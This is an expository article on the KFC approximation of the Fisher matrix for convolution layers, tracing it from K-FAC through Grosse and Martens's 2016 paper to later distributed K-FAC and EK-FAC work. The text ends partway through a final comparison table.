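# KFC: the Kronecker-factored Fisher approximation for convolution layers

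## Before 2016: the Fisher matrix and K-FAC for fully connected layers

KFC (Kronecker Factors for Convolution) approximates the Fisher matrix of a convolutional neural network, which processes images by sliding small filters across them. The Fisher matrix is a table of curvature information with one entry for every pair of weights in the network. Training algorithms can use its inverse to take better steps, but for a network of useful size the matrix is too large to store or invert. Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, showed how to replace the part of the matrix for each convolution layer with two small matrices. Researchers have since used the same family of methods to trace a language model's output back to the training examples that influenced it.

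KFC extends K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which the same two researchers had published a year earlier for networks without convolutions. Most of KFC's mathematics comes from K-FAC, which addresses a weakness of ordinary training.

### Why gradient descent is slow

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the training examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves that weight downhill in proportion to the slope. This works poorly when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others.

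For a loss ½(100x² + y²) with two weights, x and y, the slopes are 100x and y, so a gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, x overshoots by more each time and diverges. With η = 0.01, x reaches its minimum in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to reach a hundredth of its starting value. Dividing each slope by its curvature, 100 for x and 1 for y, brings both weights to the minimum in a single step with η = 1.

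In a real network the steep and shallow directions are mixtures of many weights, so the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix. Let h be the loss, ∇h its gradient and C a matrix of curvatures. Near the current weights, a step v changes the loss by roughly ∇hᵀv + ½vᵀCv, and the v that minimises this expression is −C⁻¹∇h. Newton's method takes C to be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This is a bad choice for neural networks because their losses are not bowl-shaped, and Newton's method moves towards any point where the gradient is zero, including saddle points. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem because it is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative curvature in any direction.

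### The Fisher matrix and the natural gradient

Write θ for all the weights together and p(y|x, θ) for the probability that the network gives to label y on input x. The loss is −log p, averaged over the training set. Write Dθ for the gradient of −log p on one input and one label. The Fisher matrix is

F = E[Dθ Dθᵀ],

so its entry for two weights is the average product of their two derivatives. The inputs in this average come from the training set. The labels do not: they are random draws from the network's own predictions. If a classifier gives a picture 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the label is "cat" seven times out of ten, whatever the picture shows.

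Shun-ichi Amari introduced the natural gradient, F⁻¹∇h, in 1998. Its original justification is based on how much the predictions change, and has little to do with curvature. When the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the predictions change by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The natural gradient follows the direction of most improvement per unit of this change, whereas plain gradient descent uses the change in the weights.

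The Fisher matrix is linked to curvature through the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The second contains the network's second derivatives multiplied by the remaining errors. G keeps only the first term, so it approaches the true Hessian as the errors shrink.

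F and G are equal in the most common settings. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) work through the case of a classifier whose final softmax step turns outputs into probabilities σ and whose loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label. In this case H = diag(σ) − σσᵀ, which doesn't depend on the label, so averaging over labels drawn from the model leaves H unchanged and F = G. The same holds for regression with squared loss, where H is the identity matrix. In general, the equality requires an output distribution from the exponential family, with the network's outputs as its natural parameters.

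### The empirical Fisher

Many programs skip the sampling and use the training labels in the formula for F. Machine-learning researchers call the result the "empirical Fisher", although it is not a sample estimate of F, because the training labels do not come from the model. Martens warned in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that it is considerably less useful than F as a curvature matrix.

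Least-squares regression shows the problem with the empirical Fisher. With f the prediction and r the error on an example, F is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, while the empirical Fisher is the average of r² ∇f ∇fᵀ. As the model fits the data better, F approaches the Hessian but the empirical Fisher approaches zero, so the inverse of the empirical Fisher grows without bound. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives this example and also compares the two matrices on small linear problems. The empirical-Fisher step sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient on the Boston regression data, but it did fine on the a1a classification dataset. Kunstner and colleagues chose simple problems as counterexamples to the usual arguments for the empirical Fisher, so the results do not measure how much harm it does in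 a large network. Somewhat related optimisers, most notably the widely used Adam, do work. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that these methods succeed by reducing the effect of gradient noise rather than by capturing curvature. Dangel and colleagues still described the question as partly open in 2025.

Saving computation is a weak reason to use the empirical Fisher instead of F. Sampling one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation. During training, sampling does require an extra backward pass, which carries derivatives from the output back through the layers, because the ordinary gradient needs the real labels.

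### The size problem and the older remedies

F has one row and one column for each weight in the network, and networks in 2016 already had tens of millions of weights. Treating each layer separately still leaves very large matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of F is 10⁶ by 10⁶. Storing that block at four bytes per entry takes 4 terabytes, and inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

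One old remedy keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. This requires storing just one number per weight and inverting the matrix with one division per weight, but it discards all information about how weights interact. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, estimate that diagonal methods need roughly 10,000 to 100,000 updates on typical problems, against about 100 for methods that account for the full curvature. Many practitioners saw so little gain from diagonal methods that they stayed with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, usually with momentum, a running accumulation of past steps. TONGA (2008) kept more of the matrix, with a block for each unit of the network, but it had to invert one matrix per unit.

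The 100-update figure is for Hessian-free optimisation, which Martens published in 2010. It uses the conjugate-gradient algorithm to solve Fv = −∇h without forming F, because the algorithm needs only products of F with vectors, which can be computed exactly. But each update may need tens or hundreds of these products, and each product takes about as much computation as an SGD update. The algorithm must also keep its curvature estimate fixed on one batch of data while it iterates, so it processes far less data than SGD in the same time.

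### K-FAC, step by step

K-FAC was designed to produce updates nearly as good as the Hessian-free ones with a few times the computation of SGD. It first treats the derivatives in different layers as uncorrelated, which leaves one block of F per layer and zeros elsewhere. This approximates F itself poorly. In a small digit classifier, Martens and Grosse found substantial entries between layers in F but much weaker ones in its inverse, and the update uses only the inverse.

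Now take a single fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output. It receives a vector of activations a, with an extra 1 appended to take care of the bias terms, and computes pre-activations z = Wa. Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to z. Backpropagation then gives the weight gradient for one example as an outer product:

DW = g aᵀ.

The derivative for the weight from input j to output i is simply gᵢaⱼ. Stacking the columns of DW into one long vector turns g aᵀ into a ⊗ g, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product: multiply every entry of the left-hand matrix by the whole of the right-hand one. The layer's block of F is therefore

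E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ].

Nothing within the layer is approximate so far. The block is an average of Kronecker products, one for each example and sampled label. K-FAC's central step assumes that the activations are statistically independent of the derivatives, which moves the average inside:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

The activation factor A is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, and the derivative factor S is the second-moment matrix of the derivatives with respect to the layer's pre-activations.

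Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and do not expect it to become exact under any realistic conditions. The error depends on higher-order statistics that vanish when activations and derivatives are jointly Gaussian, but Martens and Grosse knew of no reason to expect a joint Gaussian distribution. Their evidence for the approximation was that A ⊗ S reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix in the digit classifier. That network had hidden layers of only 20 units, small enough to compute F in full, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

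Two identities make the approximation pay. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. And multiplying a stacked matrix V by a Kronecker product needs only ordinary small multiplications: (A ⊗ S)vec(V) = vec(SVAᵀ). With V as the layer's gradient matrix ∇h, and A symmetric, the approximate natural gradient for the layer is

S⁻¹ (∇h) A⁻¹.

For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC replaces a block of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each, which cuts the inversion from around 10¹⁸ operations to a few billion. Without damping, the K-FAC update also equals a plain gradient step in a transformed network whose activations and derivatives have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation within a layer. In the two-weight example, the transformation corresponds to rescaling x until the valley becomes a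 round bowl.

K-FAC estimates A from the normal forward pass and S from one extra backward pass with sampled labels. It keeps running averages of both, so the estimates use data from many batches without growing in size. Curvature changes slowly enough that Martens and Grosse recomputed the inverses only every 20 updates. They compared K-FAC with well-tuned SGD with momentum on three standard autoencoder problems, in which a deep network learns to compress and reconstruct images, and measured only training error. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per update and was much faster in wall-clock time. Without its own form of momentum, however, it was not significantly faster than the baseline.

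Tom Heskes proposed a very similar block-diagonal Kronecker approximation in 2000, before K-FAC, and inverted it with the same identity. He computed S exactly, which takes a lot of computation for networks with many outputs, and he set the damping by hand to a fixed value. Martens and Grosse describe his work as the closest to theirs and consider their different treatment of damping one of the reasons K-FAC worked.

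### Damping

Damping means adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to the curvature matrix before inverting it. This keeps the curvature in every direction at least λ. Otherwise, where the estimated curvature is close to zero, the inverse would produce a very large step, far outside the region where the quadratic approximation to the loss is accurate. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds a term of the same form, so λ can include both.

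Unfortunately A ⊗ S + λI is no longer a single Kronecker product. An exact inverse is still possible, but K-FAC usually spreads the damping over the two factors:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (S + (1/π)√λ I).

Multiplying out the factored form gives A ⊗ S + λI plus two unwanted terms, π√λ (I ⊗ S) and (1/π)√λ (A ⊗ I). The positive number π balances these two terms and is usually set to the square root of the ratio of A's average eigenvalue to S's. Martens and Grosse found that the factored form often worked better than the exact one, for reasons they called "somewhat mysterious".

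On one of the autoencoders, the raw K-FAC step failed to lower the loss at all unless the damping was very strong. The full algorithm therefore rescales each step using a product with the exact Fisher matrix F, and adjusts the damping during training.

### Convolution layers and the sum over positions

A convolution layer takes a stack of grids, called feature maps, and applies the same small filters at every position. Programs usually carry this out as matrix multiplication. They cut out the patch of input around each position t, flatten it into a vector aₜ, and compute zₜ = Waₜ. So the layer is a fully connected one with a single weight matrix W, applied to every patch of the image. Grosse and Martens use the second convolution layer of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 image classifier, as their example. It has 48 input maps, 128 output maps, 5 × 5 filters and 27 × 27 = 729 positions. Each patch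 holds 48 × 25 = 1,200 numbers, plus a 1 for the bias, which makes W a 128 × 1,201 matrix. The layer's Fisher block has about 23.6 billion entries. (The paper prints 60.5 billion, apparently from a slip in multiplying out the number of weights.)

This reuse of weights, known as weight sharing, breaks K-FAC's derivation at the point where the gradient was a single outer product. Every position contributes to the gradient of the same W:

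DW = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ.

The second moment of a sum contains every pairing of its terms, so the Fisher block becomes

Σₜ Σₜ′ E[aₜaₜ′ᵀ ⊗ gₜgₜ′ᵀ].

The AlexNet layer has 729², or 531,441, pairs of positions. Assuming that activations are independent of derivatives still splits each term into a Kronecker product, but the terms differ from pair to pair, and a sum of different Kronecker products is not generally a single Kronecker product. Felix Dangel's post *KFAC explained* describes the same problem for the Hessian, which is a Kronecker product for each example in a linear layer without further assumptions, but not in a convolution layer. K-FAC has no rule for the products between positions, so it has no single A and S to invert.

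## 2016: the extension to convolution layers

Grosse and Martens recovered a single A and a single S for each convolution layer by adding two assumptions to the one K-FAC already makes. Their method, KFC, covers only the convolution layers. The fully connected layers of the same network keep ordinary K-FAC, and pooling layers have no block in the Fisher matrix because they have no weights.

### The assumptions

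KFC keeps K-FAC's assumption that the activations are independent of the derivatives. In a convolution layer, this has to hold for every pair of positions.

KFC also assumes spatial homogeneity, which means that an activation has the same average at every position in the image, and that the average product of two activations, or of two derivatives, depends only on the displacement between their positions. Grosse and Martens consider this "fairly innocuous", since a convolution layer already treats positions alike by applying the same filter at each one.

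Finally, KFC assumes that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated. Because the labels come from the model's own predictions, each derivative averages to zero, so "uncorrelated" means that E[gₜgₜ′ᵀ] is zero whenever t and t′ differ. This seems like the most severe of the three assumptions, and is the one Grosse and Martens checked on trained networks.

### From 531,441 products to one

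With activations independent of derivatives, the double sum over positions in the layer's Fisher block becomes

Σₜ Σₜ′ E[aₜaₜ′ᵀ] ⊗ E[gₜgₜ′ᵀ].

For AlexNet's second convolution layer, this is still a sum of 531,441 different Kronecker products. Under homogeneity the right-hand factor depends only on the displacement d = t′ − t, so it can be written S(d), and all pairs with the same displacement share it:

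Σ_d (Σₜ E[aₜaₜ₊dᵀ]) ⊗ S(d).

On a 27 × 27 grid each component of d runs from −26 to 26, which makes 53 × 53 = 2,809 displacements and as many Kronecker products. If derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated, S(d) is zero for every displacement except d = 0. One product remains:

(Σₜ E[aₜaₜᵀ]) ⊗ S(0) = A ⊗ S.

This is Theorem 1 in the paper. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published it, asked whether the assumption about derivatives was necessary or merely worked well enough. Without the assumption, 2,809 products remain, and their sum can't be inverted efficiently unless it is approximated in some other way.

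### Counting positions at the edge

Theorem 1 also gives A entry by entry, and here the border of the image matters. Each row of A belongs to an input map j and an offset δ from the centre of the filter. The entry for (j, δ) and (j′, δ′) is

β(δ, δ′) · R(j, j′, δ′ − δ),

where R is the average product of an activation in map j and an activation in map j′ at displacement δ′ − δ. The factor β counts the positions at which both offsets land inside the map. At the edge, part of the filter hangs over the border, where the activations are zero by definition and add nothing to the sum. For a one-dimensional map of length T,

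β(δ, δ′) = T − max(δ, δ′, 0) + min(δ, δ′, 0).

For an image, β is the product of one such count for the rows and one for the columns.

Take a map of length 3, a filter with offsets −1, 0 and 1, and activations that are all 1. R is then 1 everywhere, and the weight part of A is just the table of counts:

```
2  2  1
2  3  2
1  2  2
```

The offset 0 always lands inside the map, which gives the 3 in the middle. The offsets −1 and 1 both land inside only when the filter is at the central position, which gives the 1 in the corners. With zeros beyond the border, the three patches are (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and their outer products sum to the same matrix. Appending a 1 to each patch for the bias adds a row and a column, each with the entries 2, 3, 2 and 3.

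### Estimating the factors without negative eigenvalues

A program has to estimate these averages from data. The obvious method, measuring R for each displacement and putting the result into the formula with β, can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues. These would bring back the negative curvature that the Fisher matrix was chosen to avoid. Grosse and Martens saw training diverge for this reason.

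A single image with activations 1, 2, 1 produces the problem. The average square is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, the average product of neighbours is 2, and the product of the two ends is 1. Multiplying these by the counts gives the matrix on the left below. The matrix on the right is the sum of the outer products of the actual patches, (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0).

```
4  4  1        5  4  1
4  6  4        4  6  4
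1  4  4        1  4  5
```

The left-hand matrix has determinant −6 and an eigenvalue of about −0.18. The right-hand matrix has only positive eigenvalues.

Theorem 2 justifies using the patches. For a batch of M images and |T| positions, stack all the patches as the rows of a matrix P and all the sampled derivatives as the rows of a matrix Q. The estimates are

A ≈ PᵀP / M and S ≈ QᵀQ / (M|T|).

For any vector v, vᵀPᵀPv is the squared length of Pv, so it cannot be negative, and the same argument applies to Q. The factor |T| appears only once because A is a sum over positions and S is an average. These estimates are convenient to compute because convolution programs already build P and Q, in the same memory layout, for the forward and backward passes.

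Setting β to |T| everywhere, as if the image had no border, would also prevent negative eigenvalues. But Grosse and Martens found that this gave very inaccurate estimates, especially in the higher layers, where the filters are about as large as the feature maps.

For AlexNet's second convolution layer, KFC stores a 1,201 × 1,201 matrix for A and a 128 × 128 matrix for S. Together they have about 1.46 million entries, some 16,000 times fewer than the 23.6 billion in the exact block. The paper gives a larger figure for the exact block because it counts 245,760 weights instead of 153,600. One of the ICML reviewers caught the error and supplied the right totals, though the reviewer misstated the filter size as 8 × 8. Grosse and Martens left the old figures in the published version.

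### Testing the assumptions on trained networks

To test whether derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated, Grosse and Martens trained two small image classifiers with SGD for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. They trained one on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and the other on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which contains digits cropped from photographs of houses. They then sampled labels from each network's predictions, backpropagated the derivatives and plotted the correlations for three arbitrarily chosen feature maps in every convolution layer.

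The derivatives were very weakly correlated, both between positions and between maps. The exceptions were modest correlations between maps in the first layer of each network and between positions in the top convolution layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

The cause was max-pooling, which divides a feature map into small groups of positions and passes on only the largest activation in each. The other activations get a derivative of zero, so two neighbours rarely both have non-zero derivatives. When Grosse and Martens retrained the networks with average pooling, which gives every position in a group an equal share of the derivative, the correlations became much stronger. How well KFC's assumption of uncorrelated derivatives holds therefore depends on the architecture, and the evidence for it comes from networks with max-pooling. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network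 Architectures* (2023) later gave a theoretical counterpart to this result. In deep linear networks with convolutions and average pooling, KFC's formula is not exact, but another way of handling the sum over positions is exact under the conditions that make K-FAC exact without weight sharing.

The activations in the same networks were strongly correlated, both between neighbouring positions and between maps, although the derivatives were nearly uncorrelated.

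### The contrast with PRONG

This difference separates KFC from the closest competing method at the time, Projected Natural Gradient Descent (PRONG), which Desjardins, Simonyan and colleagues introduced in *Natural Neural Networks* (2015). PRONG periodically rewrites the network so that each layer's activations are white, meaning they have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation with each other. Plain SGD in the rewritten network then approximates a natural-gradient step. In convolution layers, PRONG whitens only across feature maps and treats the pixels of a map as independent samples. For AlexNet's second layer, it would need a 48 × 48 matrix of activation statistics, while KFC uses a 1,201 × 1,201 matrix.

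Grosse and Martens showed that an idealised PRONG, with exact statistics and no boundary counts, amounts to another Kronecker approximation of the Fisher matrix. It shares KFC's assumptions of independence and homogeneity, and also assumes that activations at different positions are uncorrelated and that S is a multiple of the identity matrix. In their networks, the assumption about S held up well but the one about activations did not. The latter is hard to defend even for the input, because neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar. Most of the variation is therefore in broad, smooth patterns, and the loss may curve much more sharply in the corresponding directions, which PRONG does not account for.

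So KFC's advantage over PRONG should come mostly from the larger A. Desjardins and colleagues had also tried whitening the derivatives, but dropped the idea because it was generally less stable in deep networks. An ICML reviewer urged Grosse and Martens to add a training run with PRONG's approximation, which would have measured how much the spatial correlations help. The published paper includes the mathematical comparison but not the training run.

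The undamped KFC update leads to a network that computes the same function whether or not the feature maps are shifted, rescaled or linearly mixed in the same way at every position, before or after the nonlinearity. Whitening methods are designed to exploit this property. Because KFC keeps it, KFC should get the benefit of centring or normalising the activations without any change to the network.

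### Training with KFC-pre

For their experiments Grosse and Martens put the approximation into a simple algorithm called KFC-pre. It is SGD with momentum, except that the damped S⁻¹(∇h)A⁻¹ takes the place of each layer's gradient ∇h. ("Pre" stands for preconditioner, the usual name for a matrix that rescales the gradient in this way.)

KFC-pre first estimates A and S for every layer on the full training set and inverts them. For each new batch, it computes the ordinary gradient, multiplies it by the stored inverses and scales the result by the learning rate to get a step v. It then estimates vᵀFv on a quarter of the batch, using exact products with F. This quantity is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after the step. If vᵀFv is above 0.3, KFC-pre shrinks the step to bring it down to 0.3. This happened only near the start of training,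 when the curvature changes fast. The algorithm then adds the step to the momentum, updates the weights and keeps a running average of them, which it returns at the end.

KFC-pre refreshes the factors and their inverses only periodically, so they are out of date most of the time. Grosse and Martens chose the intervals so that an epoch took less than twice as long as with SGD, and the stale curvature did not seem to hurt progress per epoch very much. A second ICML reviewer worried about the inversions, which the program ran on the CPU, whereas the other heavy computation ran on the GPU. The periodic refresh limits the time spent on inversions, and Grosse and Martens pointed out that the CPU could do them in the background, although their own program did not.

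Grosse and Martens also tried the full K-FAC algorithm, which adjusts the learning rate, momentum and damping during training. It performed about as well as KFC-pre, and the values it chose hardly changed. The same settings had varied considerably on the autoencoders in the 2015 K-FAC paper, so adjusting them automatically was apparently less useful for these networks.

### Results

The CIFAR-10 network had three convolution layers and one fully connected layer, and the SVHN network had three of each. Both were published designs that others had carefully tuned, and the GPU code was optimised for SGD, so SGD was a strong baseline. Adam, Adagrad and RMSProp did no better than well-tuned SGD with momentum. All the timings come from a single GPU.

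| Target | KFC-pre | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 19% test error | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 6% training error | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| SVHN, 2.78% test error | 120 minutes | not reached in 250 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 10% training error, batches of 4,096 | 300 updates | 6,000 updates |

The speed-up on CIFAR-10 was threefold for test error and more than sevenfold for training error. The 2.78% error for SVHN is the figure that network's designer had reported.

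The last row of the table instead counts updates with batches of 4,096 images. At that size, the gradient contains little noise and curvature becomes the main obstacle, so SGD gains little from still larger batches, whereas KFC-pre can take better steps. Grosse and Martens used the number of updates as a stand-in for time on many machines, which can share the work within a batch but must take the updates one after another. On a training set of 50,000 images, 300 such updates are about 25 epochs and 6,000 are about 490. They did not run a distributed version, so they showed the 20-fold saving only in updates, not in hours.

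Grosse and Martens also combined KFC-pre with batch normalisation, an architectural change that rescales each layer's pre-activations using the statistics of the current batch. KFC-pre was considerably faster than SGD on the CIFAR-10 network both with and without batch normalisation, and it kept the lower test error that batch normalisation brings. The two methods were therefore not redundant, even though KFC already gets the benefit of normalised activations. Two choices weaken the comparison a little. Because the batch-normalisation code was slow, Grosse and Martens used timings from the networks without it. They also switched off weight decay to give all the networks the same objective, which made every test error worse than in the original design.

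### Limits and the reviewers' doubts

Grosse and Martens tuned both algorithms on training error, because they were studying optimisation, and they advise treating the comparisons of test error with caution. For SGD this made little difference, since the learning rates that worked best on the training set also worked best on the test set. For KFC-pre, the choice of batch size involved a trade-off between training and test error. With batches of 512, the size used for the reported times, its test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off at 18.5% after 5 minutes and the network then began to overfit. With batches of 128 it reached 17.5% after 5 minutes and 16% after 35, better than the 18% published for that network, but it did far worse on the training set. One ICML reviewer asked why KFC-pre ended with a higher test error than SGD on CIFAR-10, and this trade-off is at least part of the explanation.

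The same reviewer asked for a small experiment with the exact natural gradient, to separate its effect from the effect of approximating it. This is a fair request, but the paper includes no such experiment. The correlation plots test one assumption, and no experiment measures how much speed is lost by using the whole approximation. The reviewer who worried about the inversions also could not tell whether the SGD baseline used classical momentum or Nesterov's variant, which the reviewer believed converges faster on these datasets. The published version gives the momentum parameter, 0.9, but not the type.

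KFC also could not handle every image network of the time. Some of the better CIFAR-10 networks used locally connected layers, which have a separate filter at each position, and Grosse and Martens had to leave them out. The networks they used were small even for 2016. Desjardins and colleagues had already trained a much larger network on ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, using eight GPUs and a variant of PRONG. Training with that variant was faster at first than with batch normalisation, but the final error was about the same, 28.9% against 28.6%.

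## 2017 to 2026: use in training, and the eigenvalue correction

KFC's largest reduction in updates, 20 times fewer than SGD, came from training a small network on a single GPU. On ImageNet, K-FAC with KFC's convolution factors also needed fewer updates than most SGD runs, but the reduction in training time was much smaller, and the fastest SGD systems still trained in less time.

### Distributed K-FAC

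*Distributed Second-Order Optimization using Kronecker-Factored Approximations* (Ba, Grosse and Martens, 2017) divided the work among several processors. Most of them compute gradients on parts of a large batch, as in distributed SGD. Another estimates A and S from its own data, while CPUs invert the factors in the background. Training uses the latest available inverses instead of waiting for new ones. Ba and colleagues simulated this system on one server with eight GPUs. An update took only 5–10% longer than an SGD update with the same batch size.

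Very wide layers needed a further approximation. The first fully connected layer of AlexNet receives 256 feature maps of 6 × 6 positions, so A would be a 9,216 × 9,216 matrix. Ba and colleagues replaced it with the Kronecker product of a 36 × 36 matrix for positions and a 256 × 256 matrix for feature maps. Even then, they could refresh the inverses only once every few hundred updates, but K-FAC trained AlexNet 1.5 times as fast as SGD with batch normalisation.

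On GoogLeNet, another image classifier, K-FAC was 3.5 times as fast as SGD with standard batch normalisation. Part of this gap came from computing the normalisation statistics on chunks of 32 images, as programs usually do. Larger chunks made SGD about twice as fast, which reduced K-FAC's advantage to a factor of 1.5–2. As the batch size increased from 256 to 2,048 images, K-FAC's progress per training image stayed nearly constant, while SGD's fell rapidly. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became the standard test of training speed, the reported speed-up was for the early stages of training.

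### Large batches on ResNet-50

Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, objected that the SGD baseline in these experiments reached only around 70% accuracy, when good SGD runs reached 75–76%, so K-FAC's advantage was not obvious. Ba and colleagues had used simple data preparation because they were studying speed rather than final accuracy.

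Osawa and colleagues used K-FAC to train ResNet-50 to about 75% accuracy with every batch size they tried. Increasing the batch size from 4,096 images to 16,384 cut the number of updates by a factor of four, from 10,948 to 2,737. A further eightfold increase, to 131,072 images, cut it by a factor of only 2.8, to 978.

Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning*, then cut the training time from 10 minutes to 5.5. One of their economies was to use the empirical Fisher, which saves the extra backward pass. They also listed the best SGD results, some of which are shown here:

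| Optimiser and hardware | Batch size | Updates | Minutes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC, 1,024 V100 GPUs | 32,768 | 1,760 | 5.5 | 75.4% |
| SGD, 1,024 TPUs | 32,768 | 3,519 | 2.2 | 76.3% |
| SGD, 2,048 P40 GPUs | 65,536 | 1,800 | 6.6 | 75.8% |
| SGD, 2,048 V100 GPUs | 81,920 | 1,440 | 1.2 | 75.1% |

At the same batch size, K-FAC needed half as many updates as SGD. But the fastest SGD run used a larger batch, which let it reach about 75% in fewer updates. It also took 0.05 seconds per update, compared with 0.187 for K-FAC. The hardware differed, so the difference in time can't be attributed to the optimiser alone.

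In *Convolutional Neural Network Training with Distributed K-FAC*, Pauloski, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared K-FAC with SGD more directly, on one GPU cluster. K-FAC reached the 75.9% accuracy required by the MLPerf benchmark in 18–25% less time than SGD. They computed the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A and S instead of inverting the damped factors, which let them add λ exactly to each eigenvalue of A ⊗ S. In a CIFAR-10 test with batches of 1,024, this raised K-FAC's accuracy from 91.71% to 92.92%, compared with 92.69% for SGD. The benefit may depend on the problem, since Ba and colleagues had found factored damping better on ImageNet.

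The strongest counter-evidence is from Ma, Montague and colleagues (2019), in *Inefficiency of K-FAC for Large Batch Size Training*. They used K-FAC and SGD to train residual networks on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on SVHN, with batches from 128 to 16,384 and 64 settings of each optimiser at every batch size. Both optimisers showed diminishing returns from the smallest batch size onward, and K-FAC fell further short of ideal scaling than SGD did, even though the comparison counted only updates and ignored the time K-FAC spends on inversions.

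These results are hard to reconcile with the 20-fold saving of 2016. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues used batch normalisation throughout, which already removes some of the uneven curvature that K-FAC corrects. They also tuned SGD's momentum for each batch size, whereas the 2016 and 2017 experiments fixed it at 0.9. K-FAC's advantage with large batches therefore seems to depend on the network and on how SGD is tuned.

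### Cheaper factors for convolution layers

Making A smaller also saves time. In *An Evaluation of Fisher Approximations Beyond Kronecker Factorization* (2018), Vincent, Ballas and colleagues tried two coarser versions of KFC. One treats activations at different positions as uncorrelated, and the other keeps correlations only within groups of feature maps. Both split the factors into small blocks that can be inverted separately.

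For AlexNet's second convolution layer, leaving out the bias, the first version would replace a 1,200 × 1,200 matrix with 25 blocks of 48 × 48, one for each position in the filter. Inverting the blocks would take about 1/625 of the computation. This version also brings back PRONG's assumption, which failed in Grosse and Martens's own networks. Even so, the coarser versions substantially sped up K-FAC on VGG11 and ResNet-50, with similar or better test error. At least for these networks, the benefit of using the spatial correlations in A apparently didn't justify the extra computing time.

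### EK-FAC: keeping the directions and measuring the curvature

EK-FAC makes the approximation more accurate instead. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, started from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the two factors. Write A = U_A Λ_A U_Aᵀ and S = U_S Λ_S U_Sᵀ, where the columns of each U are eigenvectors and each Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Then

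A ⊗ S = Q (Λ_A ⊗ Λ_S) Qᵀ, with Q = U_A ⊗ U_S.

Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of this matrix means rotating the gradient with Qᵀ, dividing each coordinate by its eigenvalue, and rotating back with Q. Each eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is the product of an eigenvalue of A and one of S, so in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2,000 eigenvalues determine all one million divisors. These divisors generally differ from F's curvature along the same directions.

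EK-FAC keeps Q and measures the divisors directly. For each direction i, it takes the second moment of the layer's gradient along that direction,

sᵢ = E[(QᵀDθ)ᵢ²],

and approximates the layer's block of F by Q diag(s) Qᵀ. This requires one additional number per weight.

The correction partly removes K-FAC's independence assumption. If u is an eigenvector of S and v an eigenvector of A, the gradient gaᵀ has the coordinate (uᵀg)(vᵀa) in the direction they define. K-FAC's eigenvalue for this direction is E[(uᵀg)²] · E[(vᵀa)²], the product of two averages. EK-FAC uses E[(uᵀg)²(vᵀa)²], the average of the product, which is correct even when activations and derivatives depend on each other. In a convolution layer, the measured eigenvalue also includes the products between positions that KFC drops. EK-FAC still uses the eigenvectors of S and A, which depend on the original assumptions.

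### Why the error is never larger

The Frobenius error of an approximation is the square root of the sum of its squared errors over all entries. Rotations do not change it, so for any diagonal matrix D,

‖F − QDQᵀ‖ = ‖QᵀFQ − D‖.

The entries of D affect only the diagonal of the matrix on the right. Setting D to the diagonal of QᵀFQ, whose entries are the sᵢ, makes the diagonal errors zero and so minimizes the total error. K-FAC also uses a diagonal matrix in this basis, Λ_A ⊗ Λ_S, so its error is never smaller than EK-FAC's.

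Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and two equally likely cases. In the first case, the input is (2, 0) and the derivative is (1, 0). In the second, they are (0, 1) and (0, 2). The factors are A = diag(2, 0.5) and S = diag(0.5, 2), so the eigenvectors are simply the coordinate axes, and each direction is a single weight:

| Weight | True second moment | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
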